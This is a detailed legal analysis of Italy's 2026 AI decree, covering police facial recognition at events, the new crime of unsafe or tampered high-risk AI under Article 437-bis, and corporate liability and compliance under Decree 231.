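The opposition accused the government of mass surveillance. L'Eco Vicentino reports that Filippo Sensi, a Democratic Party senator, called the draft another brick in "the police state to come". In June the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had promised "no Big Brother" and no mass filing of people. Padella (2026) replied in *AI Act all'italiana* that the draft authorised the police to collect the faces of everyone at a public event, including demonstrations. Padella was right about the draft's wording. The minister could cite the deletion rule and the ban on scraping, but neither prevented the police from processing the faces of people nobody suspected.

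The governing parties disagreed too. il Giornale describes a week of friction between Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, and its partner Forza Italia, but doesn't specify what each wanted. Giulio Terzi of Brothers of Italy said the text already complied with the AI Act. Forza Italia's leader, Antonio Tajani, said the EU had given guidelines and Italy would follow them. In the lower house's committee on EU affairs, Forza Italia's Cristina Rossello had drafted an opinion reflecting some of the experts' criticisms, and the committee postponed the vote. Marianna Madia, an opposition member, told Avvenire that the majority had stopped the opinion because it was unwelcome. The other committees that Avvenire lists approved the draft decree, with the opposition voting against it.

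### Which objections did the August changes answer?

| Objection to the draft | Change reported in August or later | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Software would process every visitor's face in advance | No biometric processing before a crime | Largely |
| Police would authorise their own searches | A judge authorises certain targeted searches | Partly, since officers can still order a first identification |
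| No express ban on scraped databases in criminal investigations | A general ban on creating them | Probably |
| Vague exceptions to deleting data from unlawful live searches | A reference to Decree 51/2018 | No |
| No clear list of venues | None reported | No |
| Seven days is too long to keep innocent people's data | None reported | No |
| The article should not apply to demonstrations | None reported | No |

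The change on advance processing is the most important. After a peaceful match, the system deletes 40,000 pictures without having measured any of the faces. If il Giornale describes the final text accurately, Padella's statement that the government ignored the data protection authority is too strong. Studio Cataldi's summary supports il Giornale's account, because it mentions "images of faces" linked to tickets, whereas the draft mentioned biometric data.

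But a single crime is enough to remove this protection. If someone breaks a window at a march of 20,000 people, the police can have the software measure thousands of faces to find him. They must act proportionately and could limit the search to one street and one half-hour, but the draft does not explicitly require such limits. The expert who raised the scraping objection wanted parliament to delete the article, or at least to exclude public demonstrations. Excluding them would have answered the opposition's strongest point, but it would also have made it harder to identify people who attack others at a march.

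Article 10 sets no minimum level of seriousness for the offence, which adds to this concern. La Notizia points to Hungary, where the police have been able to use facial recognition since April 2025 to identify people who join a banned Pride march. Italy has no such rule, but if parliament made attending a banned march an offence, everyone there would be a suspect, and Article 10 as drafted would allow the police to search for all of them.

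After a live search without valid permission, the police must delete the data, except any they obtained lawfully "on another legal basis". The authority wanted the law to define these cases. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the authority feared the exception would weaken the safeguards in Decree 51/2018, but that the August text merely referred to that decree. A police force could therefore argue that it may keep some images after an unlawful search, and a court would have to decide whether the other legal basis existed.

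In October, after riots in Milan, Brothers of Italy promoted facial recognition as a way to identify even rioters who cover their faces. Il Primato Nazionale points out that the technology depends on what the camera can see. A balaclava hides most of what the software measures. At a stadium, officers might use a masked man's clothes to trace him back through the recordings to the gate, where he had to show his face. A march may have no such gate, so police are most likely to have clear pictures of people who did not cover their faces.

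## Proving or defending a charge of unsafe high-risk AI

Article 12 of the decree gives prosecutors a new charge against people who make high-risk AI, use it at work or tamper with it. The offence, Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code, carries a prison sentence even if nobody is hurt.

### The four paragraphs

The first paragraph covers people who intentionally leave out safety measures. According to Mondaq's summary of the published text, these are the technical measures required for designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk system, and they must be suited to preventing malfunctions or changes in how it works. The paragraph also covers leaving out human oversight measures. A company that sells traffic-light software with no way for an operator to take over a junction has left out an oversight measure, even if the software works as designed.

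The second paragraph punishes tampering with a system that was previously sound. It applies only if the act is not a more serious offence. A hacker who gave crossing traffic green lights at the same time in order to kill people would instead face a charge of *strage* (massacre), which carries at least fifteen years in prison.

The third paragraph extends the first to gross negligence. It does not cover tampering, although LaC News24's *Nel codice penale introdotto il reato sui sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* reports that it does.

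The fourth paragraph covers professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight. It doesn't mention technical measures, so a city that fails to install a security update does not commit this offence.

| Conduct | Danger to life, or to public or individual safety | Danger to State security |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional omission (paragraph 1) | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Tampering (paragraph 2) | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |
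| Grossly negligent omission (paragraph 3) | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Intentional omission of oversight by a professional user (paragraph 4) | Check the Official Gazette | Check the Official Gazette |

The table's figures for gross negligence are based on Domani's report that the sentence is reduced by between a sixth and a third. A five-year maximum falls to 4 years 2 months with a cut of a sixth, and to 3 years 4 months with a cut of a third. To show the widest range, the table applies the larger cut to the minimum and the smaller cut to the maximum. Italian courts can suspend sentences of up to two years, so many first offenders convicted of gross negligence would probably not go to prison.

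Neither Mondaq nor Domani gives a penalty for professional users. Open reports that danger to State security raises the penalty for "omissions" to between two and eight years, without distinguishing makers from users. This suggests that professional users face the same penalties as makers, but the evidence is weak, because a government that wanted to treat users more leniently could also have lowered their sentences.

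### What changed from the draft

Mondaq presents the separate paragraph for professional users as the main change. A less noticed change lowers the maximum penalties for endangering public safety. The explanatory report that the government sent to the Senate with the draft puts this danger in the higher bracket, together with danger to State security, but the published article puts it in the lower one. The maximum for an intentional omission that endangers public safety fell from eight years to five, and the maximum for tampering from ten to six. This matters to a maker of traffic lights, because faulty lights endanger anyone who drives through the junction. LaC News24 still gives the old brackets.

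The government also seems to have changed the offence of tampering. The draft offence applied only to cases not covered by the first paragraph, and the explanatory report says it was aimed at people without lawful control of the system. Mondaq's summary of the final text mentions neither limit. If the traffic company itself issued an update that removed the check against conflicting green lights, this would have looked like an omission under the draft. A prosecutor could now try to call it tampering, which carries a higher sentence. The defence would answer that the government wrote the second paragraph, on tampering, for outsiders.

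Finally, the published article drops the word "concrete" before "danger", as the passages quoted in Libero's *Scatta il reato di IA insicura* confirm.

### What does the prosecution have to prove?

Once the prosecution has shown that the system is high-risk, a charge under the first paragraph has five elements:

1. **A required measure.** A rule required a particular safeguard, and that safeguard was suited to preventing the malfunction. Since the AI Act's own duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, the rule may have to come from elsewhere.
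2. **Its omission.** The defendant had the job and the power to adopt the measure and did not do so.
3. **The mental state.** The defendant acted intentionally or with gross negligence.
4. **A danger.** Someone's life or safety, or the security of the State, was at risk.
5. **The link.** The danger came from the omission.

In a tampering case, the prosecution must prove an act of interference instead of the first two elements, and must also prove that the defendant acted intentionally. If the defendant is a professional user, the prosecution must show that the missing measure was human oversight.

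The prosecution must tie the second element to a named person, because criminal responsibility is personal under Article 27 of the Constitution. If a manager overruled an engineer's written request for a safeguard, the engineer has a good defence but the manager does not.

The crime does not cover acts or omissions that ended before 30 September 2026. A developer who finished and sold a system in 2025 therefore has a strong defence, unless the company still produces or sells it. A city that has run the same system without supervision since 2025 has a weaker defence, because its omission continues.

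### Danger without injury

Italian criminal lawyers distinguish between abstract and concrete danger. Drink-driving is an abstract danger offence. The legislature has decided that driving over the limit is dangerous, so a court convicts the driver even if the road was empty. In a concrete danger offence, the court must find that a real danger arose in the case before it.

Neither kind requires an injury. Whether a missing safeguard kills someone often depends on luck, such as whether a driver brakes in time, but the person who left it out has behaved equally badly either way.

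Article 437-bis almost certainly still requires concrete danger, although it omits the word "concrete". Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, which covers the published text, classifies it that way. On that reading, a computer malfunction or a gap in the paperwork is not enough. The wording supports this too, because the danger must result from the omission, and a court cannot simply presume that it did. Convicting for abstract danger would also exceed the delegation, which refers to "concrete danger", as Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) sets out.

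Suppose the traffic software gives a green light in two crossing directions for nine seconds. If this happens at rush hour and a bus has to brake hard, there is clearly a danger. If roadworks have closed the junction, there is none. If it happens at four in the morning on an open but empty road, the court has to decide how likely it was that two cars would arrive during those nine seconds. It may find that there was a danger on a ring road but not in a village.

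Danger is harder to establish before anything has gone wrong. An inspector might discover the flaw while all the sensors are still working. If the software runs 300 junctions, each junction has two sensor failures a year, and one failure in ten produces conflicting green lights, the city can expect about sixty such incidents a year. A prosecutor could then reasonably argue that drivers are already in danger. If the flaw instead needs a combination of failures that would occur once in a thousand years, the company has broken a safety rule without creating a concrete danger.

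### What counts as intent?

A manager acts intentionally if she knows that the software lacks a required safeguard and releases it anyway, even if she doesn't want anyone to get hurt. In Italian law, intent can also include seeing a serious possibility and accepting it to achieve one's goal.

It is less clear whether the manager must also have known about the danger. Intent normally has to cover every element of an offence. But the explanatory report describes punishment as conditional on a concrete danger, and under Article 44 of the Criminal Code a condition of punishment need not be intended. If courts read the article that way, a manager who honestly believed the omission was harmless could still be guilty of the intentional offence. The better view is that intent must extend to the danger, because the danger turns the omission from a regulatory breach into a crime.

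A company may also argue that it believed its system was not high-risk. Under Article 47 of the Criminal Code, a mistake about a law other than criminal law can exclude punishment if it leads to a mistake about the facts of the offence. Italian courts apply this narrowly and often treat rules that a criminal provision relies on as part of criminal law, so the argument is weak. A written classification prepared by someone competent before the sale would still make intent harder to prove.

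For professional users, the article uses the word "intentionally", which Italian courts usually take to exclude people who merely accept a risk. The head of a traffic department who leaves the control room empty to save on salaries omits oversight intentionally, because the omission is how she saves the money. If she simply forgot to replace an operator on sick leave, the omission would not be intentional.

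A prosecutor might charge the forgetful user under the first and third paragraphs. In Cyber Security 360's close paraphrase, the first paragraph punishes "anyone" who omits human oversight measures, and its list of stages from design to marketing seems to apply only to the technical measures. But a court should reject the charge, because if the first paragraph covered users, gross negligence by a user would be a crime and the fourth paragraph would have almost no effect.

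### The older crime on workplace safety devices

The new article comes directly after Article 437, which punishes people who intentionally fail to install equipment or signs meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work, or who remove or damage them. The explanatory report says the new article was placed there because the two offences have a similar structure.

The best-known prosecution under Article 437 followed a fire that killed seven workers at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in December 2007. The company planned to close the plant and had put off spending on fire protection. Italian courts convicted managers of intentionally omitting precautions because they had chosen to do without fire protection equipment. For the deaths, the courts convicted them only of negligent homicide, because they had not accepted that workers would die. A similar case under Article 437-bis might involve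 an executive who cancels a safety test to meet a delivery date.

Article 437-bis, the AI offence, requires proof of danger, whereas Article 437 does not mention danger and courts generally treat it as implicit in the missing device. Article 437 carries six months to five years in prison, or three to ten years if a disaster or accident follows. None of the accounts of Article 437-bis mentions a similar increase. If two cars collided at the faulty junction and someone died, prosecutors would have to add a charge such as negligent homicide.

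The gap in penalties is wider for negligence. Under Article 451 of the Criminal Code, negligently omitting firefighting or rescue equipment at work carries at most one year in prison or a fine. Omitting an AI safeguard through gross negligence can carry more than four years in prison. Some difference is justified because the AI offence requires a danger and a serious lack of care, but a factory manager who carelessly leaves out fire extinguishers may endanger just as many people.

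### A near miss at a junction

Suppose the traffic company sells its software to a city in January 2027. In March a sensor fails at a busy junction, traffic on both crossing roads gets a green light for nine seconds, and a bus brakes just in time to avoid a crash. The company never tested what the software does when a sensor fails. The prosecutor charges the manager who approved the release.

| Element | Evidence for the prosecution | Evidence for the defence |
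|---|---|---|
| Required measure | A binding rule on signal controllers that forbids conflicting green lights | No rule in force in January 2027 required this test |
| Omission | Test plans, source code and the release checklist | Records of equivalent tests; a separate device that blocks conflicting lights |
| Mental state | An email postponing the test; earlier fault reports | A supplier's assurance; no earlier fault of this kind |
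| Danger | Camera footage, traffic counts and the bus driver's testimony | Low speeds, good visibility, or a closed road |
| Link | A simulation in which the test reveals the fault | A simulation in which the test misses it; changes by the city |

The outcome could depend on the first element. A European standard, EN 12675, sets functional safety requirements for traffic signal controllers, but the prosecutor would need a law or regulation that makes it compulsory, because a technical standard does not bind a company on its own. The contract with the city might require compliance, but the defence would object that a private agreement cannot define a crime.

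To prove the omission, the prosecutor can seize the company's records without needing the disclosure order that the decree created for civil claims. Investigators should copy the version of the software that was running that morning, since a later update may behave differently. If a technical examination could destroy or alter the evidence, the defence has the right under Italian procedure to attend with its own expert.

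Proving the link means showing what would have happened if the company had carried out the required test. In the *Franzese* judgment of 2002, which concerned a doctor's omission, the Court of Cassation held that a court can convict only if the evidence in the particular case proves beyond reasonable doubt that the missing act would have prevented the result. A general statistical probability of a better outcome is not enough. For the junction, experts could run the same sensor failure through the test the company should have done. If the software fails every time, the company would have found the fault. If it fails once in fifty runs, a single test would probably have missed it, and the prosecutor would have to show that the rule required more than one.

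The defence might also discover that the city had switched off a separate device that blocks conflicting lights. This would help the manager most if the company had designed the software to run only with that device and had said so in the instructions. It would help much less if the company knew that cities often switch the device off.

### When is negligence gross?

The explanatory report says that the offence should cover only glaring breaches of the rules of care, because the technology changes quickly and national, EU and international standards exist side by side. Studio Cataldi suggests that courts examine whether the defendant could actually have known of the risk, whether warnings were ignored, and whether tools to prevent the danger were available. In the traffic case, an engineer's earlier report of a sensor fault would probably be enough to make the negligence gross. Even without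 a warning, the prosecutor could argue that every developer of road equipment knows that sensors fail.

The government modelled Article 437-bis on a rule for doctors. The report cites Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, introduced in 2017, which covers doctors who cause death or injury through lack of skill. As enacted, that article mainly protected doctors who followed suitable official guidelines. It did not contain the words "gross negligence", which the Court of Cassation later read into it. Article 437-bis adopts the gross negligence threshold but not the protection for following guidelines. The government could hardly have copied that protection, because AI developers do not yet have comparable guidelines, but developers therefore lack the advance guidance on avoiding liability that the medical rule gave doctors.

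Before the decree, Maiello (2025) asked whether heavy use of AI in hospitals might lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from prosecution. The final text removes much of that worry for this crime, because a doctor who uses high-risk AI commits it only by intentionally omitting oversight. Doctors who negligently harm a patient can still face the ordinary charges.

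#### Can anyone foresee what a model will do?

A person is negligent only if they could have foreseen and avoided the danger. Fragasso, in *La responsabilità penale del produttore di sistemi di IA*, argues that people who make and use AI partly lose control over its decisions, which could undermine the usual ways of attributing a crime to someone. Rinaldini fears that punishing every technical mistake would discourage innovation and push the most careful companies out of the market.

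Much depends on how precisely the defendant had to foresee the failure. Italian courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of event. A dangerous response to a broken sensor is easy to foresee, even though nobody at the traffic company could have predicted that this junction would show two green lights on a particular day.

Unpredictability can also count against the developer. A company that knows it cannot predict what its model will do has more reason to put a fixed limit on what it can do. A simple circuit that never gives crossing roads a green light at the same time works whatever the model does, and a company that left it out could not defend itself by saying the model was unpredictable.

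Medical software is a harder case because it often has no such circuit. A program that reads brain scans may miss strokes in patients with an unusual implant, and only a doctor can recognise the error. Failing to test the program on anyone over seventy looks like gross negligence, but failing to anticipate the implant does not if the developer tested the program on a broad range of patients and told hospitals to have every scan checked.

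Courts should also consider what the system replaced. Fragasso cites estimates that self-driving cars could cut road accidents by 90 per cent if most road users adopted them. Traffic software might similarly prevent many collisions while causing a few. That benefit is a reason not to treat every remaining risk as a crime, though it doesn't excuse leaving out a cheap safeguard.

### Is the crime precise enough?

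Meta complained that the draft gave no objective measure of a suitable safeguard and no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that guarantees immunity. It also told parliament that different judges could reach different conclusions about the same technology, and that some might do so without understanding it.

Italian constitutional law tolerates more vagueness than Meta implies. In 2008 the Constitutional Court upheld the offence of causing "another disaster", in Article 434 of the Criminal Code, because courts could work out the phrase's meaning from the surrounding articles and the purpose of the law. Article 437-bis is fairly specific by comparison. It limits the types of system and danger it covers, and its technical measures must be both required and suitable. If "required" refers to rules that already bind the company, as it seems to, developers can look those rules up.

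AI developers have less guidance than employers have on workplace safety. Employers can look up in detailed regulations which guard each machine needs. The equivalent standards for AI are late, and someone developing a new kind of system may find no rule that describes a suitable safeguard. Meta's objection is strong in that situation. A court can meet it by acquitting whenever the prosecution cannot identify such a rule, but some dangerous omissions would then go unpunished until the EU duties begin.

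The provision on human oversight is more vulnerable. The words "required" and "suited" seem to describe only the technical measures, so the article gives developers little help in deciding how much oversight is enough. Article 14 of the AI Act describes oversight reasonably well, and courts will probably use it, but until December 2027 they would be using prison sentences to enforce a standard that EU law does not yet enforce.

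### Did the government stay within its mandate?

A defendant can also argue that the government created an offence that parliament had not authorised. The Constitutional Court takes such arguments seriously in criminal cases. In 2022 it struck out words that a legislative decree had added to the offence of trafficking in doping drugs, because parliament had told the government only to move existing offences into the Criminal Code.

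The first paragraph stays within the mandate if courts require concrete danger, and the third and fourth paragraphs are narrower than the mandate. The tampering offence is the most open to challenge. The mandate's instructions, as set out in Agenda Digitale, call for offences centred on the failure to adopt or update safety measures, and a hacker who alters a system commits no such failure.

The explanatory report says the second paragraph completes the first, because it would be illogical to punish someone who leaves a system unprotected but not the outsider who attacks it, whose conduct is worse. The government can add that the delegation's general subject was the unlawful development and use of AI. This defence is reasonable but not conclusive. Other offences, including unauthorised access to computer systems and damage to them, already cover much of what hackers do. Many attackers would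 therefore face prosecution without the second paragraph, so it was less necessary than the report suggests.

The government may have made the crime narrower than parliament asked. Parliament's mandate covered failing to update safety measures as well as failing to adopt them, but accounts of the published article mention only failing to adopt them, at stages that end with marketing. Suppose the traffic company learns of the flaw six months after the sale and does nothing. Even if the danger is obvious and the correction would take a day, the omission does not clearly fall under any of the article's four paragraphs. Prosecutors could argue that the correction is part of production, but Italian law forbids courts to extend a crime by analogy. If people were hurt, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary negligence offences.

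Some of these problems began with parliament. Before the decree, Picotti warned that the delegation would lead to new crimes of omission without clear guiding criteria. Parliament did specify the kind of conduct, the danger and the possible mental states, which is much more than it specified for policing. But it didn't say which safety measures it meant, and the government didn't settle this either.

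### What Meta asked for

Meta objected to having criminal liability at all. It argued that the AI Act relies on administrative fines, and that a company that complied with the Act could operate freely in 26 member states but face prosecution in Italy for the same conduct. Meta conceded, however, that member states have discretion in criminal matters. The conflict it describes would mostly disappear if courts required a breach of a binding rule, because a company that had met all its duties would then seldom have omitted a required measure.

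It also asked parliament to tie the danger to a failure to carry out risk management under Article 9 of the AI Act. Mondaq's summary of the published article contains no such link. The link would have made it easier to predict what conduct is criminal, but because Article 9 has been postponed, it would also have delayed much of the crime's effect.

On tampering, Meta pointed out that "alteration" was undefined and might cover routine updates, model changes and tests. Nearly all of this work is protected because the offence requires both danger and intent. A developer who tests an update on a copy of the system endangers nobody, but testing it on live traffic might put people in danger, and it is hard to see why that should always be lawful.

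Meta also feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people do to their systems. The second paragraph punishes only the person who tampers. A developer could be charged under the first paragraph for leaving out protection against tampering, but the charge would be for the developer's own omission.

Meta's complaint about the severity of the penalties is partly mistaken. Meta presented three to ten years as the penalty for the whole offence and warned against punishing negligent omissions as if they were serious intentional crimes. Even in the draft, that range applied only to the most serious form of tampering, which must be intentional. The government has since lowered the penalties for endangering public safety, though not for gross negligence as such.

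Meta's most practical request was that courts use independent technical experts or consult the regulators. Italian criminal procedure already provides for an expert whenever a case needs specialist knowledge, but judges may struggle to find AI experts who have never worked for the defendant or its competitors.

### Is Italy the first in Europe?

LaC News24's headline describes Italy as first in Europe. Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, more cautiously calls the article one of the first cases of specific criminal liability for people who develop, modify or use high-risk AI without adequate safeguards. According to Meta, Denmark is the only other member state whose rules implementing the AI Act include criminal provisions, and these are limited to fines. If so, Italy was not the first to use criminal law, but it may well be the first to provide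 prison sentences specifically for unsafe high-risk AI.

Other countries can punish the same conduct under general laws. In France, a person who deliberately breaks a specific safety duty and exposes someone to an immediate risk of death or serious injury can go to prison for a year, whether or not AI is involved. Italy's article differs mainly in that it carries heavier sentences and covers gross negligence.

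Open and Domani explain the article in force with hypothetical examples involving traffic lights and a bank, and neither mentions an actual investigation. This is unsurprising after about two months, because the crime does not cover conduct before 30 September and Italian investigations are confidential in their early stages. The first cases may well involve tampering, or a professional user who deliberately removed human supervision, because a prosecutor can bring those charges without first identifying a technical rule that the developer broke.

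## When the company is liable and how it can protect itself

The manager who approved the untested traffic software can go to prison under Article 437-bis. Her employer can also face a fine and a temporary ban on public contracts under Legislative Decree 231/2001 (Decree 231), often in the same trial. Italian law calls the company's liability administrative, but a criminal court decides the case.

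### When does a crime count against the company?

Decree 231 covers only the crimes on its list, so a company can avoid liability under it even when executives are convicted. In 2009 a train carrying liquefied gas derailed at Viareggio in Tuscany, and the explosion killed 32 people. Italian courts convicted railway executives, but in 2021 the Court of Cassation cleared the companies under Decree 231. Negligent homicide is on the list only if it involves a breach of workplace safety rules, and the Court found no such breach.

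If the traffic company's software had killed a passing driver in August 2026, the company would have owed damages, but the same gap would probably have spared it a Decree 231 fine. Since 30 September 2026, Article 25-vicies of Decree 231 has listed Article 437-bis, so prosecutors can charge the company even if nobody gets hurt.

For a company to be liable, the offender must be someone who runs the company or one of its units, or someone who works under their supervision. Decree 231 exempts the State, regions and municipalities, so it does not apply to the city that bought the software. An official who deliberately emptied the control room could go to prison, but the city would not pay a fine. A company that operated the lights for the city would generally not be exempt, even if the city owned the company.

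#### What does a company gain from an omission?

The offender must also have acted in the company's interest, or the company must have gained an advantage. The Court of Cassation held in 2014, in the ThyssenKrupp steelworks fire case, that courts must look for this benefit in the careless conduct, not in its result. Otherwise the requirement would seem a poor fit for Article 437-bis, since a company doesn't profit from a result such as conflicting green lights.

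Suppose the missing sensor tests would have cost the traffic company €40,000 and delayed the launch by two months. By skipping them, the company saved €40,000 and collected two extra months of licence fees at €25,000 a month. Studio Cataldi counts both kinds of benefit as an advantage, along with lower staff costs. The company's advantage is therefore about €90,000.

If a private operator left a control room empty, the wages it saved could also count as an advantage to the company. *Impiego di lavoratori irregolari* (Caroppo, 2026) gives an invented example in which a chain of 20 gaming halls hires staff through a cooperative that employs them illegally. The chain's advantage is the saving on wages. Outsourcing does not protect the chain, because the chain draws up the shifts itself.

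A trivial saving may not be enough to make a company liable. The Court of Cassation has required a real, appreciable benefit when the company generally follows safety rules and the breach was an isolated mistake. The company also escapes liability if the offender acted only for himself or a third party. For example, a company is not liable if a technician sabotages the lights out of spite, but it might be liable if an engineer switches off a safety check so that the company can meet a traffic-flow target in its contract.

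#### When does good organisation excuse the company?

A company can defend itself by showing that it had an organisational model before the crime and applied it. The model is a written system of controls meant to prevent listed crimes. Adopting one is not compulsory, but a company without one has little chance of using this defence.

The defence is harder to prove if the offender is a senior manager, because the company must show that its compliance model was suitable, that an independent supervisory body monitored it properly, and that the manager used fraud to evade it. If the offender is a supervised employee, the company is liable only if poor direction or supervision made the crime possible, and it is not liable if it had an effective compliance model.

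The construction company Impregilo succeeded with this defence after its chairman and chief executive misled the market about its finances. In a ruling published in 2022, the Court of Cassation held that a crime does not by itself prove that the model was inadequate. Judges must assess whether following a suitable model would have prevented the crime.

Read literally, this defence could never protect a company from liability for a senior manager's gross negligence, because a manager who carelessly forgets a test hasn't deceived anyone. A more sensible reading would excuse the company if the manager had knowingly bypassed one of its rules, for instance by releasing the software without a required second signature.

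The company can be liable even if nobody can identify the offender. Rinaldini expects this rule to matter for AI, because many people inside and outside a company may develop, configure and supervise the same system. Suppose three teams edited the traffic software and nobody knows who removed the sensor test from the release plan. The prosecutor can still charge the company, but has to prove that someone acted intentionally or with gross negligence. That will be difficult if the evidence shows only that five people each made a small oversight.

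### How could a company commit the deepfake crime?

Article 25-vicies also lists Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code, the deepfake offence that Law 132/2025 created. Individuals have been liable for it since 10 October 2025, but companies only since 30 September 2026. The offence applies to any AI system, high-risk or not, so it concerns far more companies than Article 437-bis does.

Suppose a furniture company wants a famous actress to recommend its sofas but cannot afford her. Its marketing director has software clone her voice and puts the result in a radio advertisement. The director has committed the offence if four things are true:

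- AI falsified or altered the voice, and listeners could take it for hers.
- She did not consent.
- The director knew this and published the advertisement intentionally.
- It caused her unjust harm, for example because a rival furniture maker cancelled her contract.

The company gained an advantage by saving the actress's fee. If the voice were an obvious cartoon imitation, or if she suffered no harm, there would be no crime under this article, though she might still sue. Consent to one use doesn't cover every other use, so an actress who agreed to a photograph has not agreed to voice cloning. Studio Cataldi advises companies to get specific, documented consent for cloning.

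According to Rinaldini, passing the content to a single person can be enough to commit the offence. A sales director could therefore commit it by sending one client a doctored recording in which a competitor's manager insults that client. Studio Cataldi adds that deleting the content later does not undo the crime, so any check has to come before publication.

Among the older offences, defamation might have covered some deepfakes, but the offence of spreading sexual images without consent requires a real image, according to Diritto.it, an Italian legal site. Applying it to an invented scene would probably have broken the ban on extending criminal law by analogy.

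Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. If the furniture company apologises and pays, and the actress withdraws her complaint, the case against the company usually ends as well.

### Which would hurt more, the fine or the bans?

Decree 231 sets fines in quotas, each worth about €258 to €1,549 under Article 10. Commentaries on the new decree mention no change to these values. Mondaq (2026) lists fines of 600 to 1,000 quotas for Article 437-bis and 200 to 700 for Article 612-quater.

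| Crime | Quotas | Lowest fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or altered high-risk AI (Article 437-bis) | 600–1,000 | €154,800 | €1,549,000 |
| Harmful deepfakes (Article 612-quater) | 200–700 | €51,600 | €1,084,300 |

The court sets the number of quotas according to how serious the offence was, how far the company was responsible, and what it did to repair the consequences. It then sets the value of each quota according to the company's finances. For the near miss at the junction, a court might choose 700 quotas. A small traffic company would pay €210,000 at €300 per quota, and a multinational would pay €1,084,300 at the highest quota value. The court would also confiscate the company's profit from the crime. Insurance against damages claims cannot cover the fine, because Italian law forbids insuring against such penalties.

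If the small company compensates any victims, removes the danger and adopts a working model before the trial opens, the court cuts the fine by half to two-thirds. The company would then pay between €70,000 and €105,000.

The fines under Article 437-bis are severe. In the explanatory report it sent to the Senate with the draft, the government says it used the fines for workplace deaths and serious injuries as its reference point. But a company that negligently causes a worker's death usually faces only 250 to 500 quotas, and 1,000 only in the gravest cases. A software company can therefore be fined more for endangering a driver than a factory is for negligently causing a worker's death. Article 437-bis requires intent or gross negligence, whereas ordinary negligence is enough for the workplace crimes. That justifies part of the difference, but hardly a minimum of 600 quotas when nobody was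 hurt.

#### The bans

For either crime, the court can also impose four kinds of ban:

- suspending or revoking licences and permits that helped the company commit the crime;
- banning it from contracts with public bodies;
- excluding it from public subsidies, and possibly revoking those it already has;
- banning it from advertising its goods or services.

The government left out a ban on all trading because it did not want to paralyse companies. But a ban on public contracts could have almost the same effect on the traffic company, whose customers are nearly all cities. If it earns €4.5 million a year from cities, and a third of those contracts come up for renewal each year, a one-year ban would put €1.5 million of annual revenue at risk, about seven times the €210,000 fine. For the furniture company, which sells to the public, a ban on advertising before the January sales would probably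 hurt most.

Bans normally last from three months to two years. Courts can impose them only if the company has offended repeatedly, or if it made a substantial profit and either the offender was a senior manager or serious organisational failings helped the crime happen. A company can avoid a ban by compensating victims, correcting its organisational failings and giving up the profit before the trial opens. A prosecutor can ask for a temporary ban during the investigation. Even without a ban, public bodies may exclude a bidder from a tender because of a charge under Decree 231.

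The traffic company could also argue that a near miss causes no financial damage. When the financial damage is particularly slight, Decree 231 rules out bans, halves the fine and caps it at about €103,000. The prosecutor would reply that this rule suits fraud or theft but makes little sense for crimes of danger. The wording favours the company, but a court might resist this reading because it would largely cancel the high minimum fine the government chose.

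Meta objected in particular to the advertising ban, telling parliament that it has no rational connection with missing safety measures and has traditionally applied only to crimes linked to commercial communication. Meta is wrong about past use, because after the steelworks fire an Italian court banned ThyssenKrupp's Italian subsidiary from advertising for six months and fined it €1 million. Its point about safety measures is stronger, because courts must choose a ban that helps prevent crimes of the same kind. An advertising ban would do much less to prevent crimes involving untested traffic lights than crimes involving deepfake advertisements.

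Very large companies may worry more about the separate fines for breaching the AI Act. According to Mondaq, the companion Decree 179 sets these at up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for many breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, nearly forty times the maximum under Decree 231. However, the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

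### How can a company protect itself?

It would be a mistake for a company with a high-risk system to delay adopting an organisational model, because a model adopted after the crime can reduce the fine but cannot excuse the company. Cybersecurity360 argues that Article 437-bis should in principle have no effect before December 2027, because the EU duties behind it do not yet apply, but it concedes that a judge might disagree. The deepfake offence does not depend on the EU timetable.

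#### List and classify the systems

Studio Cataldi recommends that a company keep a register of its AI systems that records each system's actual purpose, how autonomous it is, what data it uses, and whether the company develops it or only uses it. The register should include tools that departments adopted without approval, known as "shadow AI". If the company finds no high-risk system, Rinaldini says it may be enough to document this conclusion, without new procedures for Article 437-bis.

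The register is inadequate if it describes what the supplier sold but not how staff use it. Studio Cataldi notes that personnel software rarely endangers anyone when it ranks CVs, but could be dangerous if it assigned a worker to a crane without checking his licence or medical restrictions. A court would notice an incomplete register by comparing it with invoices, expense claims and network records.

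#### Put someone in charge of each system

Each high-risk system needs a named person who understands its limits and can stop it. The traffic company could name a release manager who can block an update and an engineer who can withdraw it at night. The company should test the stop procedure, since it may not work if nobody has tried it.

The usual failure is a supervisor in name only. Staff rosters might show that he was responsible for 300 junctions while also answering customers' calls on the same shift. System records might show that he approved 900 changes in an hour or never rejected one. Either would suggest to a court that he was not really checking.

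#### Revise the organisational model

Cybersecurity360 suggests that the model should make clear who can approve the launch of a high-risk system, whether someone must check the safety and oversight measures first, and whether the company can trace who made that check. For the traffic company, a good rule would be that nobody may release an update until an engineer from another team has signed the results of the sensor-failure tests.

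Lavori Pubblici adds controls on who can access and change the system, the integrity of its data, and how to suspend it after a fault. Since October 2026, companies whose AI affects the pace or organisation of work, or safety decisions, must also include that AI in their workplace risk assessment. The risk assessment and the organisational model should agree. If the assessment records that a robot's sensors often fail but the model omits the robot, a prosecutor can easily use the omission against the company.

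Many companies will probably add the two new crimes to an old model and change nothing else. A court can spot this quickly because the model will name no actual system, the engineers will not have read it, and the company will have released software without the required signature and punished nobody. Such a model may be worse than none, because it proves the company knew what it should have done.

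#### Set terms with suppliers

Contracts should require suppliers to disclose faults, help investigate incidents and let the company inspect their work. Contracts with advertising agencies need similar clauses, because the person who clones the actress's voice may work for the agency. The furniture company should ask to see her written consent before the advertisement runs.

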